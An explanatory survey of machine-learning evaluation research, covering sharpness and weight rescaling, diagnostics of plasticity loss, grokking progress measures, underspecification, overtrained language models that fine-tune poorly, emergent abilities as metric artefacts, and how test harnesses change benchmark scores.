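A parallel argument applies to sharpness, the speed at which the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Laurent Dinh and colleagues made it in 2017, and Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, take it as a starting point. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The smallest such network has two weights:

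$f(x) = v \cdot \max(0,\, u x)$

A network that multiplies its input *x* by two weights, *u* and *v*, gives the same output for every *x* whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. If it has learned to output 1 when *x* is 1, with loss (*uv* − 1)², one common measure of sharpness is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, which is 2(*u*² + *v*²). This sum is 4 for the first pair of weights and about 200 for the second. The second network is therefore about fifty times as sharp by this measure, although both make the same predictions.

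Multiplying each second derivative by the square of its weight fixes this particular fault. The index then becomes 4*u*²*v*², which is 4 for both versions. Adjustments of this kind may be one reason a sharpness measure ranked first in Jiang and colleagues' comparison.

The rescaling arguments prove that the size of the weights and unadjusted sharpness have no effect of their own on generalisation, but these measures could still be useful for ordinary networks, which nobody has deliberately rescaled. Cheng and colleagues suggest that *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, may keep the scales of different layers in balance, so that the size of the weights remains informative.

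### Sharpness and complexity together

Some of the measures in Jiang and colleagues' study combined sharpness and the size of the weights in a single formula. These measures reached a Ψ of only 0.360 and 0.398, and removing weight size from the formula made little difference. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the formula was at fault, and that sharpness and complexity might work better as two separate numbers.

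The method compares networks in pairs. If one network is both less sharp and less complex than the other, it should have the smaller gap. The *contradiction rate* is the proportion of such pairs in which it has the larger gap. If sharpness and complexity were unrelated to the gap, the rate would be about 50%. The method makes no prediction when one network is sharper and the other more complex, so it leaves those pairs out.

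Cheng and colleagues paired four versions of sharpness with four of complexity. The contradiction rate depended heavily on the size of the weight changes used to measure sharpness. For ResNet18, a standard image network, trained without batch normalisation (a step that keeps the inputs to each layer on a common scale), the rate was 49.5% when they paired the parameter norm with sharpness measured for very small changes. It fell to 3.4% when they used random changes about half as large as the weights.

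Rescaling still caused problems in a pooled set of networks with four different designs. This large-scale sharpness had a contradiction rate of 29.9% when paired with the parameter norm, but only 2.1% when paired with a *function norm*, which depends only on the size of the network's outputs for a fixed set of inputs. Shifting scale from one layer to another doesn't change the outputs, so it can't change the function norm.

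These results are much better than those of earlier studies, but the target was different. Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues predicted differences in the rate of errors, whereas Cheng and colleagues predicted differences in loss, which also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose a network scores the wrong one of two classes 2 points higher than the right one. Its loss on that example is about 2.1. Doubling all the network's outputs raises that loss to about 4.0 without causing any more errors. Larger outputs increase the function norm and can increase the gap in loss, so part of the measure's success may come from how confidently networks err rather than how often.

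For a WideResNet without batch normalisation, all sixteen combinations had contradiction rates above 27%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better versions of sharpness and complexity would help or whether a third factor is involved. Their comparisons are also observational, so a low contradiction rate does not establish that either property causes the gap.

### Measuring the ability to keep learning

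The scale of the weights cannot affect generalisation by itself, but it can affect further learning. Suppose the correct output for both versions of the two-weight network changes from 1 to 2, and both learn by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. After one step, the balanced version's output rises from 1 to 1.44, while the lopsided version's rises to about 21. The norm and the sharpness may therefore be real causes of a different target, *plasticity*, which is a network's ability to change its predictions in response to new learning signals.

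Networks can lose plasticity when their training targets keep changing. After long training, they may learn a new task less well than an untrained network of the same design. This differs from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses its skill at old tasks. Plasticity loss is common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The agent's network predicts future reward, and its training targets depend partly on its own earlier predictions, so the targets change as it learns.

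Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, define the plasticity of a network with weights $\theta_t$ as

$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\left[\ell(\theta_t^*)\right]$

Here ℓ is the loss on a random new task, $\theta_t^*$ is the weights after a fixed amount of training on that task starting from $\theta_t$, and *b* is the loss of a simple baseline, such as always predicting the average answer. If the baseline loss is 0.5 and an untrained network gets down to 0.05, its plasticity is 0.45. If the same network can only get down to 0.30 after long training on something else, its plasticity has fallen to 0.20. This drop of 0.25 does not depend on *b*.

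To measure how well a network can fit new targets, Lyle and colleagues paused an agent's training every 5,000 steps and copied its network. They trained the copy for 2,000 steps to reproduce a random function of the images the agent had seen, repeated this for ten such functions and averaged the final losses. The agent then resumed training. They acknowledge that other kinds of new task might give different numbers. The procedure also doesn't test whether what the network learns holds for unseen data.

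Running these tests takes about four times as much training as the agent's own learning, so a cheap diagnostic would be valuable. Earlier researchers had proposed several, often as causes as well as symptoms. Lyle and colleagues examined four of them:

- the *weight norm*, the overall size of the weights;
- the *weight rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in the weight matrices;
- the *feature rank*, the same for the network's internal representation of its inputs;
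- the number of *inactive units*, which output zero for every input and so pass back no learning signal.

### When a correlation changes sign

Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents on image classification framed as a game. The agent saw an image from CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and chose one of ten actions. In one version it received a reward for naming the correct class, in another the classes were random, and in a third only one of the ten classes earned a reward. The agents also differed in their random starting points and their optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights.

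Each of the four diagnostics correlated positively with plasticity in some settings and negatively in others. In many settings there was no correlation. Agents with larger weights tended to lose more plasticity with CIFAR-10 images but slightly less with MNIST images. The sign of the correlation also depended on the images for weight rank, and on the rewards for feature rank and inactive units.

Lyle and colleagues concluded from this that if a quantity's correlation with plasticity changes sign between settings, "it can be ruled out as a causal factor". Their method follows Dziugaite and colleagues' work on prediction across environments and rests on a similar principle, that a causal relationship should hold when the environment changes.

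The principle holds for an outcome and *all* its causes together, but not for one cause taken alone. Let L be the loss of plasticity, N the weight norm and D the number of inactive units, each on a suitable scale, and suppose that both N and D do harm:

$L = N + 2D$

In setting A, N and D are independent and each has variance 1, so the correlation between N and L is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. In setting B, inactive units also stop the weights from growing, so that N = −D + *e*, where D has variance 1 and *e* is independent noise with variance 0.25. Substituting this into L = N + 2D gives L = D + *e*. The covariance of N and L is then −1 + 0.25 = −0.75, and both have variance 1.25, so their correlation is −0.6. The weight norm is equally harmful in both settings, since raising N by one unit while D stays fixed raises L by one unit. The correlation is negative in B because D is more harmful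 than N and tends to be low when N is high. A researcher who recorded both N and D could recover the correct effects in either setting.

Chance could also explain a reversal. Lyle and colleagues describe the correlations as "already quite weak". If the 128 agents were split evenly between the two sets of images, each group had 64, and two unrelated quantities often show a correlation of 0.1 in either direction in groups of that size.

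If a quantity's correlation with plasticity loss changes sign between settings, and the change is not due to chance, then that quantity does not explain plasticity loss everywhere. It is also unsafe as a diagnostic in a new setting, because nobody knows beforehand which sign to expect. Elsewhere in the same study, Lyle and colleagues state the weaker conclusion that plasticity loss "cannot be uniquely attributed to any of these properties", and their evidence supports this much better than it supports ruling the properties out as causes. A correlation with the same sign in every setting would not prove that the quantity causes plasticity loss either, because the two could share a cause.

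### Several causes of plasticity loss

A year later, in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, the same group (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described how such masking happens in real networks. They trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and drew new labels at intervals. Plasticity fell and the weight norm rose in every design, but not at the same rate. In networks with normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network on a fixed scale, performance on new labels declined smoothly as the norm grew. In networks without them, the norm rose quickly and then levelled off, because many units had become inactive and no longer passed back the signals that make weights grow. A network whose units had all stopped working could therefore have smaller weights than one that was still learning. The group concludes that the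 weight norm can be a cause of plasticity loss without rising steadily along with it, and so withdraws its earlier conclusion.

They also found causes that the four diagnostics do not directly measure. In one experiment, they trained networks to predict random numbers with a constant added to all of them, and then gave them new numbers to learn. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the new numbers, even though the first task had never changed. This matters for reinforcement learning because an agent's predictions of future reward tend to grow as it improves. In another experiment, they varied how abruptly the task changed. Redrawing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm, and redrawing larger shares did progressively more, even though the total number of redrawn labels was the same.

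Sudden label changes damage a network partly through their effect on its units. Just after the labels change, the network has to unlearn its confident old predictions, which takes large updates. These updates push some units into a range where they output zero for every input. Others become active for every input, so they only pass on a weighted sum and add nothing to what the network can represent. Lyle and colleagues call these always-active units *zombie units*. A count of inactive units misses them because they still pass back gradients.

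Lyle and colleagues call such mechanisms independent in the sense that a network can still lose plasticity through one when another is blocked. They found that combining layer normalisation with a penalty on large weights largely prevented the loss across their classification tasks. In reinforcement learning, the penalty interfered with learning, so they relied on normalisation and a different way of representing predicted rewards. The combination's success fits their view that plasticity loss has several causes, but it does not show how much each one contributes, because normalisation and weight penalties change many properties of a network at once.

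Several causes may still act through one final step. Lyle and colleagues examined three networks that had lost plasticity. One had been trained on targets with a large average, and the other two on repeatedly relabelled data, one of them with a type of unit that cannot become fully inactive. In all three, different inputs had come to push the weights in similar or opposite directions, so the network could hardly change its output for one image without disturbing its outputs for others. A diagnostic that measures a shared final step should correlate with the target in the same direction across settings, whatever the initial cause.

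In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) use the *Hessian* as a diagnostic. This is the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves as the weights change, and its *eigenvalues* give the curvature in each of a set of independent directions. They trained a network on a succession of photograph-recognition tasks. After 50 tasks, many directions still had usable curvature at the start of the next task, but by task 300 the curvature had vanished in all but a few. They call this *spectral collapse*, and argue that inactive units, falling feature rank and growing weights are different aspects of it.

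In support, they report that existing methods for preserving plasticity all prevent the collapse, though the methods target seemingly different faults. They also report that their own method, which prevents the collapse by keeping the feature rank high and penalising large weights, matches or outperforms the others. The collapse precedes the failure to learn, as it would if it were the cause, but a common cause could also produce both in that order. Their method may also help for reasons other than preventing the collapse, since it acts on both features and weights. The proposal is compatible with the 2024 evidence of a shared outcome. To establish it, researchers would have to show that networks with the same curvature keep the same plasticity regardless of changes in their units, features and weights.

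### How one diagnostic distorts another

Inactive units can stop weights from growing and can even cause them to shrink. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) compared eight training methods on a task in which a network learned to recognise a growing number of classes from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of photographs. All eight used the same network design and weight decay. The methods that left the most units nearly inactive ended with the smallest weights, whereas earlier studies had often reported that weights grow as plasticity declines. The rank correlation between the number of nearly inactive units and the size of the weights was −0.95.

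Weight decay explains this. At each training step, the learning signal moves a weight towards whatever reduces the loss, and weight decay shrinks it slightly. An inactive unit receives no learning signal, so its weights only shrink. If each step removes one part in 100,000, they lose 63% of their size in 100,000 steps. The average size of the network's weights then mostly reflects how much of the network is still active. A researcher who treated large weights as a warning sign would have rated the networks with the most inactive units as the healthiest.

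Eight methods are a small sample, and they differ in more than the number of inactive units. But the mechanism follows from how weight decay works, and it agrees with the levelling-off that Lyle and colleagues saw in 2024. It also depends on the setting. On a second benchmark, a long series of two-class photo classification tasks, the size of the weights mainly separated networks with batch normalisation from those without it, and was little help in comparing methods within either group.

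*Effective rank*, a version of the rank diagnostics, was similarly inconsistent. On the series of two-class tasks, the network with ordinary training ended with an effective rank of 92, while methods that combined batch normalisation with a weight penalty kept it between 257 and 333. On the growing set of classes, the order of the methods kept changing, and most of the differences between them were smaller than the statistical uncertainty. This weakens the case for using rank as a general sign of plasticity, but it does not test the claim about spectral collapse, which concerns the curvature of the loss.

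Robine and colleagues prefer a more direct measure of each unit, its *firing rate*, which is the share of inputs for which it is active. A unit with a rate near 0% has stopped working, and one near 100% is what Lyle and colleagues call a zombie unit. A unit separates inputs most evenly when it fires for half of them. On both benchmarks, methods that kept firing rates away from the extremes generally preserved accuracy better, and so did a controller that held each unit near 50%. Robine and colleagues plot the whole distribution of firing rates because the average would also be 50% if half the units never fired and the other half always did.

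## When the same score covers different underlying states

Like an average firing rate, accuracy and loss can hide large differences between networks. They reduce a network with thousands or billions of weights to one number, so many networks share each value. On a test of 1,000 questions, a network can get exactly 900 right in more than $10^{139}$ ways.

A network's score on a fixed test is a *many-to-one* function of its weights, meaning that different weights can produce the same score. Networks with different scores must have different weights, but networks with the same score may still differ in what they do with other inputs or in how they respond to further training. A network may also keep changing during training while its score stays flat.

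Some hidden differences matter only for certain uses of a model. For example, the balanced and lopsided versions of the two-weight network make the same predictions but respond differently to retraining.

### Grokking

Some networks fit their training data early but fail on test data for a long time before suddenly getting it right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies it in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The task was modular addition, here adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and was tested on the rest.

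Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when it rose to nearly 100%. Someone who had stopped at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised its training pairs.

To find out what had happened in the meantime, Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network does the sum. It places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. The number *a* becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number *k* is a frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. Leaving out a weight on each term, the network's score for a possible answer *c* is

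$\sum_k \cos(w_k(a + b - c))$

Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer, but a single frequency barely separates it from some wrong answers. At *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. At *k* = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so its two cosines add up to 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The loss fell by 70% when the researchers deleted all the other frequencies from the network's output, and rose considerably when they deleted any one of the five.

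They turned these deletions into two *progress measures*, which they computed throughout training:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the circular method starts to work, even if other parts of the network still interfere.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are missing. Memorised answers should draw on many frequencies, so losing five hardly affects them. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on the circular method.

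| Epochs | Ordinary losses | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, both ordinary losses were flat while the network was replacing memorised answers with a calculation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference. The memorised solution adds noise that drowns out the general one, and the test loss drops when the general one becomes competitive. Weight decay appears to drive the change, since the general solution needs smaller weights. Without weight decay, the network never generalised and excluded loss did not rise. This is a useful negative control because a good proxy should show nothing when its target is absent.

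### Measures built with hindsight

Nobody could have computed these measures during the first training run, because both depend on the five frequencies, which the researchers read off the finished network. This seriously limits their use as an early warning, but it matters less for the claim that the flat losses hid a change. Picking the frequencies at the end guarantees that restricted loss will be low at the end, but it does not explain why restricted loss starts to fall thousands of epochs before the test loss.

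Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four other random seeds, which set the starting weights. All five networks used the circular method and had almost equal test losses, but their frequencies differed.

| Run | Test loss (× 10⁻⁷) | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 2.4 | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2.07 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 2.10 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 2.05 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
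| Seed 4 | 2.33 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

One way round this is to compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the highest value. Nanda and colleagues report that this gives broadly similar curves, and it doesn't require knowing how a particular run will end. It does require knowing that networks use frequencies to solve this task, which took extensive manual analysis to establish and does not carry over to most other tasks. The objection therefore still holds for new tasks, but not for new runs of a task that someone has already analysed. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that even then the measures cannot predict when the jump will come.

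A cruder measure, the sum of the squared weights, fell during the flat period, and anyone could have computed it without understanding the algorithm. It would have shown that the network was still changing, but not whether it was improving.

Networks can also differ in the algorithm they use. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms in transformers trained on modular addition, the "Clock" and the less familiar "Pizza". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), a single network can run several algorithms in parallel.

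### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The five networks in the table can be used interchangeably to compute sums, because the training and test pairs together cover every possible sum. Most tests cover only a sample of the inputs a model will receive, and networks that agree on the sample may disagree on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

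An invented example with two weights shows how chance then decides which model comes out. Suppose a model predicts *y* as

$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$

Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1$, but $x_2$ equals $x_1$ in all the available data. A linear model then has zero error with any two weights that add up to 1, including on held-out data. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, while weights that start at −0.2 and 0.4 end at 0.2 and 0.8.

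Now suppose the two inputs become independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean squared error is

$(1 - w_1)^2 + w_2^2$

which is 0.18 for the first model and 1.28 for the second. The second model now does worse than one that always answers 0, which would have an error of 1. Nothing in the held-out scores could have warned anyone to prefer the first.

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from electronic health records. They retrained each system while varying arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, in ways that left held-out performance the same. They then ran *stress tests*, which examine behaviour that an ordinary held-out test does not. Some stress tests compare performance across groups of people. Others use data that differ from the training data in a known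 way, such as noisier images. Others change one detail of an input and check whether the output changes as it should. In all four areas, models with equivalent held-out scores performed differently on the stress tests.

Variation between copies distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which the data leads every copy to the same defect. In photographs of skin lesions, for example, doctors have often drawn ink marks around the lesions they suspect. Their judgement may rest on information that is not in the image, in which case a model needs the ink to reach the best possible held-out accuracy. Every retrained copy should then rely on the ink, and the remedy is different data. If the copies differ, some may already behave well, and the task is to find a test that identifies them. The drop on the second ImageNet test set looks more like a shared fault, since accuracy fell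 for all the models and their order barely changed.

Later work on language models fits the same pattern. Developers *pretrain* these models on a large body of general text and then *fine-tune* them on a smaller set, often instructions paired with good responses. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each at several learning rates. Among copies that had reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data, those trained at higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from the original model's.

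D'Amour and colleagues had warned that choices made for convenience, such as step sizes, could affect behaviour in this way. The parallel is incomplete because Rofin and colleagues matched the models on training loss rather than held-out loss. Some of the copies may also have followed new instructions better than others.

### Longer pretraining and fragile models

Developers generally assume that a base model with better pretraining scores will be better after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case where the model with better pretraining scores was worse after fine-tuning. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights whose developers had published *checkpoints* (copies saved at intervals during pretraining). The base model improved steadily on every test up to 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of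 words) of pretraining.

Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned the checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions and responses, choosing the best learning rate for each. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC, a reasoning benchmark. Its overall performance had dropped to the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. They call this *catastrophic overtraining*, though the losses were small.

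They did not find the effect in an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, trained on up to the same 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to show the effect. The effect also depended on what they measured. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to handle images, its score on the new task kept improving with longer pretraining, while some of its general abilities declined.

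The published checkpoints all came from one training run in which the learning rate was falling, so later checkpoints had a lower learning rate as well as more training tokens. To remove this confounder, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, which did more damage to models trained on more tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same result.

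They also give a simple model of why this might happen. A network that multiplies two *d* × *d* matrices learns a linear map one component at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a component of strength σ removes σ² from the loss, but it also gives noise another direction in which to do harm. If the noise on each weight has variance γ², learning the component changes the loss after noise by

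$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$

Take *d* = 3 and γ² = 1/6, so that $2d\gamma^2$ is 1, with components of strength 3, 2 and 0.5.

| Components learned | Loss | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.25 |

The third component makes the network perfect at its original task but worse after the disturbance. With less noise, it would have been worth learning. Similarly, a lower learning rate in fine-tuning can limit the damage to a language model, although Springer and colleagues found that it can also reduce performance on the new task.

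Rofin and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that later checkpoints of several models forget more in fine-tuning, but they attribute this fragility to the falling learning rate in pretraining "rather than token budget alone". Their best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. The model's sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply when the learning rate fell, and forgetting jumped at the same point. The number of tokens grew throughout, so it alone cannot explain the jump.

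The final learning rate cannot fully explain the fragility either, because it was zero in all of Springer and colleagues' small runs and the longer runs were still more fragile. The longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so both accounts may be partly right. Rofin and colleagues concede that their evidence is correlational. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed, which is close to Springer and colleagues' test. The two groups therefore disagree about what causes the underlying state, not about the state itself.

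How well a checkpoint fine-tunes depends on the fine-tuning method as well as on how fragile its weights are. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares an abrupt switch to instruction data with a gradual one, and with fine-tuning that keeps mixing in some of the pretraining text. Both alternatives reduced the harm from overtraining while performance on the new task stayed strong. A target such as "how well this checkpoint will fine-tune" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the fine-tuning method.

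### Measurements that separate the states

| Score | What it failed to separate | Measurement that would have done so |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test loss in modular addition | Memorised answers and a half-built algorithm | Restricted and excluded loss |
| Held-out error of retrained models | Reliance on different inputs | A stress test in which those inputs disagree, run on several seeds |
| Loss on fine-tuning data | General abilities kept or lost | The general tests, repeated after fine-tuning |
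| Pretraining loss | Robust and fragile weights | Loss after noise of a fixed size, or a trial fine-tuning |

These measurements require different amounts of prior knowledge. The progress measures can be used only if someone has already worked out the network's algorithm, which rules them out for most networks today. A stress test requires only a suspicion about what the model relies on. In the example with two inputs, a handful of cases where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ would expose the bad model, but nobody would collect them without first suspecting that it relies on $x_2$. Retraining with new seeds does not identify what to test, but it does show how much a stress test's result varies with the seed, which cannot be learned from a single trained model.

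The noise test requires no theory of the network and no fine-tuning data, so it is an easy way to screen checkpoints. But fine-tuning does not change weights at random, so a developer who already knows the data and method should use them to fine-tune several checkpoints, including earlier ones with worse pretraining scores. This is possible only if the developer has kept the earlier checkpoints.

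## How scoring rules and test setups shape the result

A developer comparing several fine-tuned checkpoints has to choose how to run the test and how to score the answers, and both choices affect the result. The same answers can look like steady progress or a sudden leap, depending on the scoring rule. One model scored 63% or nearly 100% on the same benchmark, depending on the software that ran the test.

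### Ten tokens, all or nothing

Suppose a language model must produce a ten-token answer and gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. An *exact match* rule gives credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability $p^{10}$. A more lenient rule counts the number of wrong tokens, which averages $10(1-p)$.

| *p* | Exact match | Wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
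| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.107 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.5 |

Raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than 0.03 to the exact-match score, while the smaller rise from 0.80 to 0.95 takes the score from about 0.11 to 0.60. A small test can miss the first gain entirely. On 100 questions, a model with a *p* of 0.60 will more often than not get every one wrong, as would a model that cannot do the task at all.

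Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this arithmetic in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) to explain reports of *emergent abilities*. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), performance on these abilities stays near random until models reach a critical scale, then rises well above random in a way that could not have been predicted from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that *p* may improve smoothly with scale while the scoring rule produces the jump. Multiple-choice marking can also produce a jump, because it gives credit only when the correct option has the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one.

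They tested this on arithmetic with four models of the GPT-3 family. Under exact match, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. They then rescored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match. The researchers also deliberately created similar jumps in small image-compression networks. As the networks grew, their reconstruction error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

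These experiments are convincing because they change the scoring rule while keeping the models the same. Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that over 92% of the hand-labelled cases of emergence used exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. An automatic search found possible jumps under at most five of 39 metrics, but it could have missed some. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that a series of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the search's cutoff.

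The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. If a model's errors all fell in the same answers, the exact-match score would equal *p* and there would be no artificial jump. They claimed only that some reported jumps appear to be artefacts.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters and plotted their test results against pretraining loss instead of size. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at about 25% until the loss fell to roughly 2.2, then climbed. The probability the models gave to the correct option, a continuous metric, began to climb at the same point.

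They also tried the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but this was not progress on the task. A model that knows nothing and gives each option a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$

and the models had not yet beaten that. A model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, so it could halve its score by becoming less confident, without learning a single answer. A smooth metric can therefore show progress that has not happened.

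Du and colleagues found that performance rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. Their result is stronger evidence that some abilities are hard to predict from weaker models than that these abilities appear all at once. A later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), gave another reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A forecast has to cover the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4, it gets the question right when three wrong options share the rest equally, but wrong when one of them has 0.5.

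Jumps can also come from training only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the models split into one group that could do the longer sums and another that mostly could not. The share of successful models grew fairly gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model per size would see a jump whenever a model from the weaker group happened to be followed by a model from the stronger group at the next size up.

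The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of loss. They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion weights, after resetting its last layers 80 times and retraining it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. One group scored near 0% because its models did not answer in the multiple-choice format, while the other scored 25% or more, and the split also appeared in the loss. The groups differed mostly in whether they followed the test's format, which is more like the nuisance in the earlier laboratory example than like knowledge of the exam subjects.

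In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small language models through training, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a time that depended on the seed. At the same point, the model's *attention patterns*, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, changed from nearly uniform to focused. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the checkpoint from before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. This intervention supports a causal link between the attention patterns and the improvement, which the timing alone could not.

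Probability can also make steady change look sudden. If its natural logarithm rises steadily from −8 to −1, the probability stays below 0.05 for most of that time and then climbs to 0.37. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), which defends the metric explanation, proposes rescoring benchmarks with continuous measures such as log-probability, and accepts that a jump in the continuous measure would be evidence against that explanation. The split that Zhao and colleagues found in the loss is harder to dismiss as an effect of the scale, because loss is already a logarithm.

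*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. Grokking shows why this is difficult to determine. In modular addition, the test loss dropped suddenly even though it is a continuous metric and the network had been building its circular method for thousands of epochs.

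A smoother metric is not always more valid. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that researchers should also ask what a metric means for mastery of the task. Nine correct digits are useless to someone who needs a ten-digit account number, so exact match closely matches what they need, and the jump from 0.11 to 0.60 is a real gain. For forecasting the next model's performance, *p* is the better metric because it was already rising before the jump.

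### One model, two harnesses

A model's *harness* is the software around it during a test, which supplies the prompts, tools and memory, and often the scoring. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can affect the result. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

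ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two headline scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its models. This harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

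The headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts. The 62.7% score used the maximum setting, while the 99.9% score used "high", which is two steps lower.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
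| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

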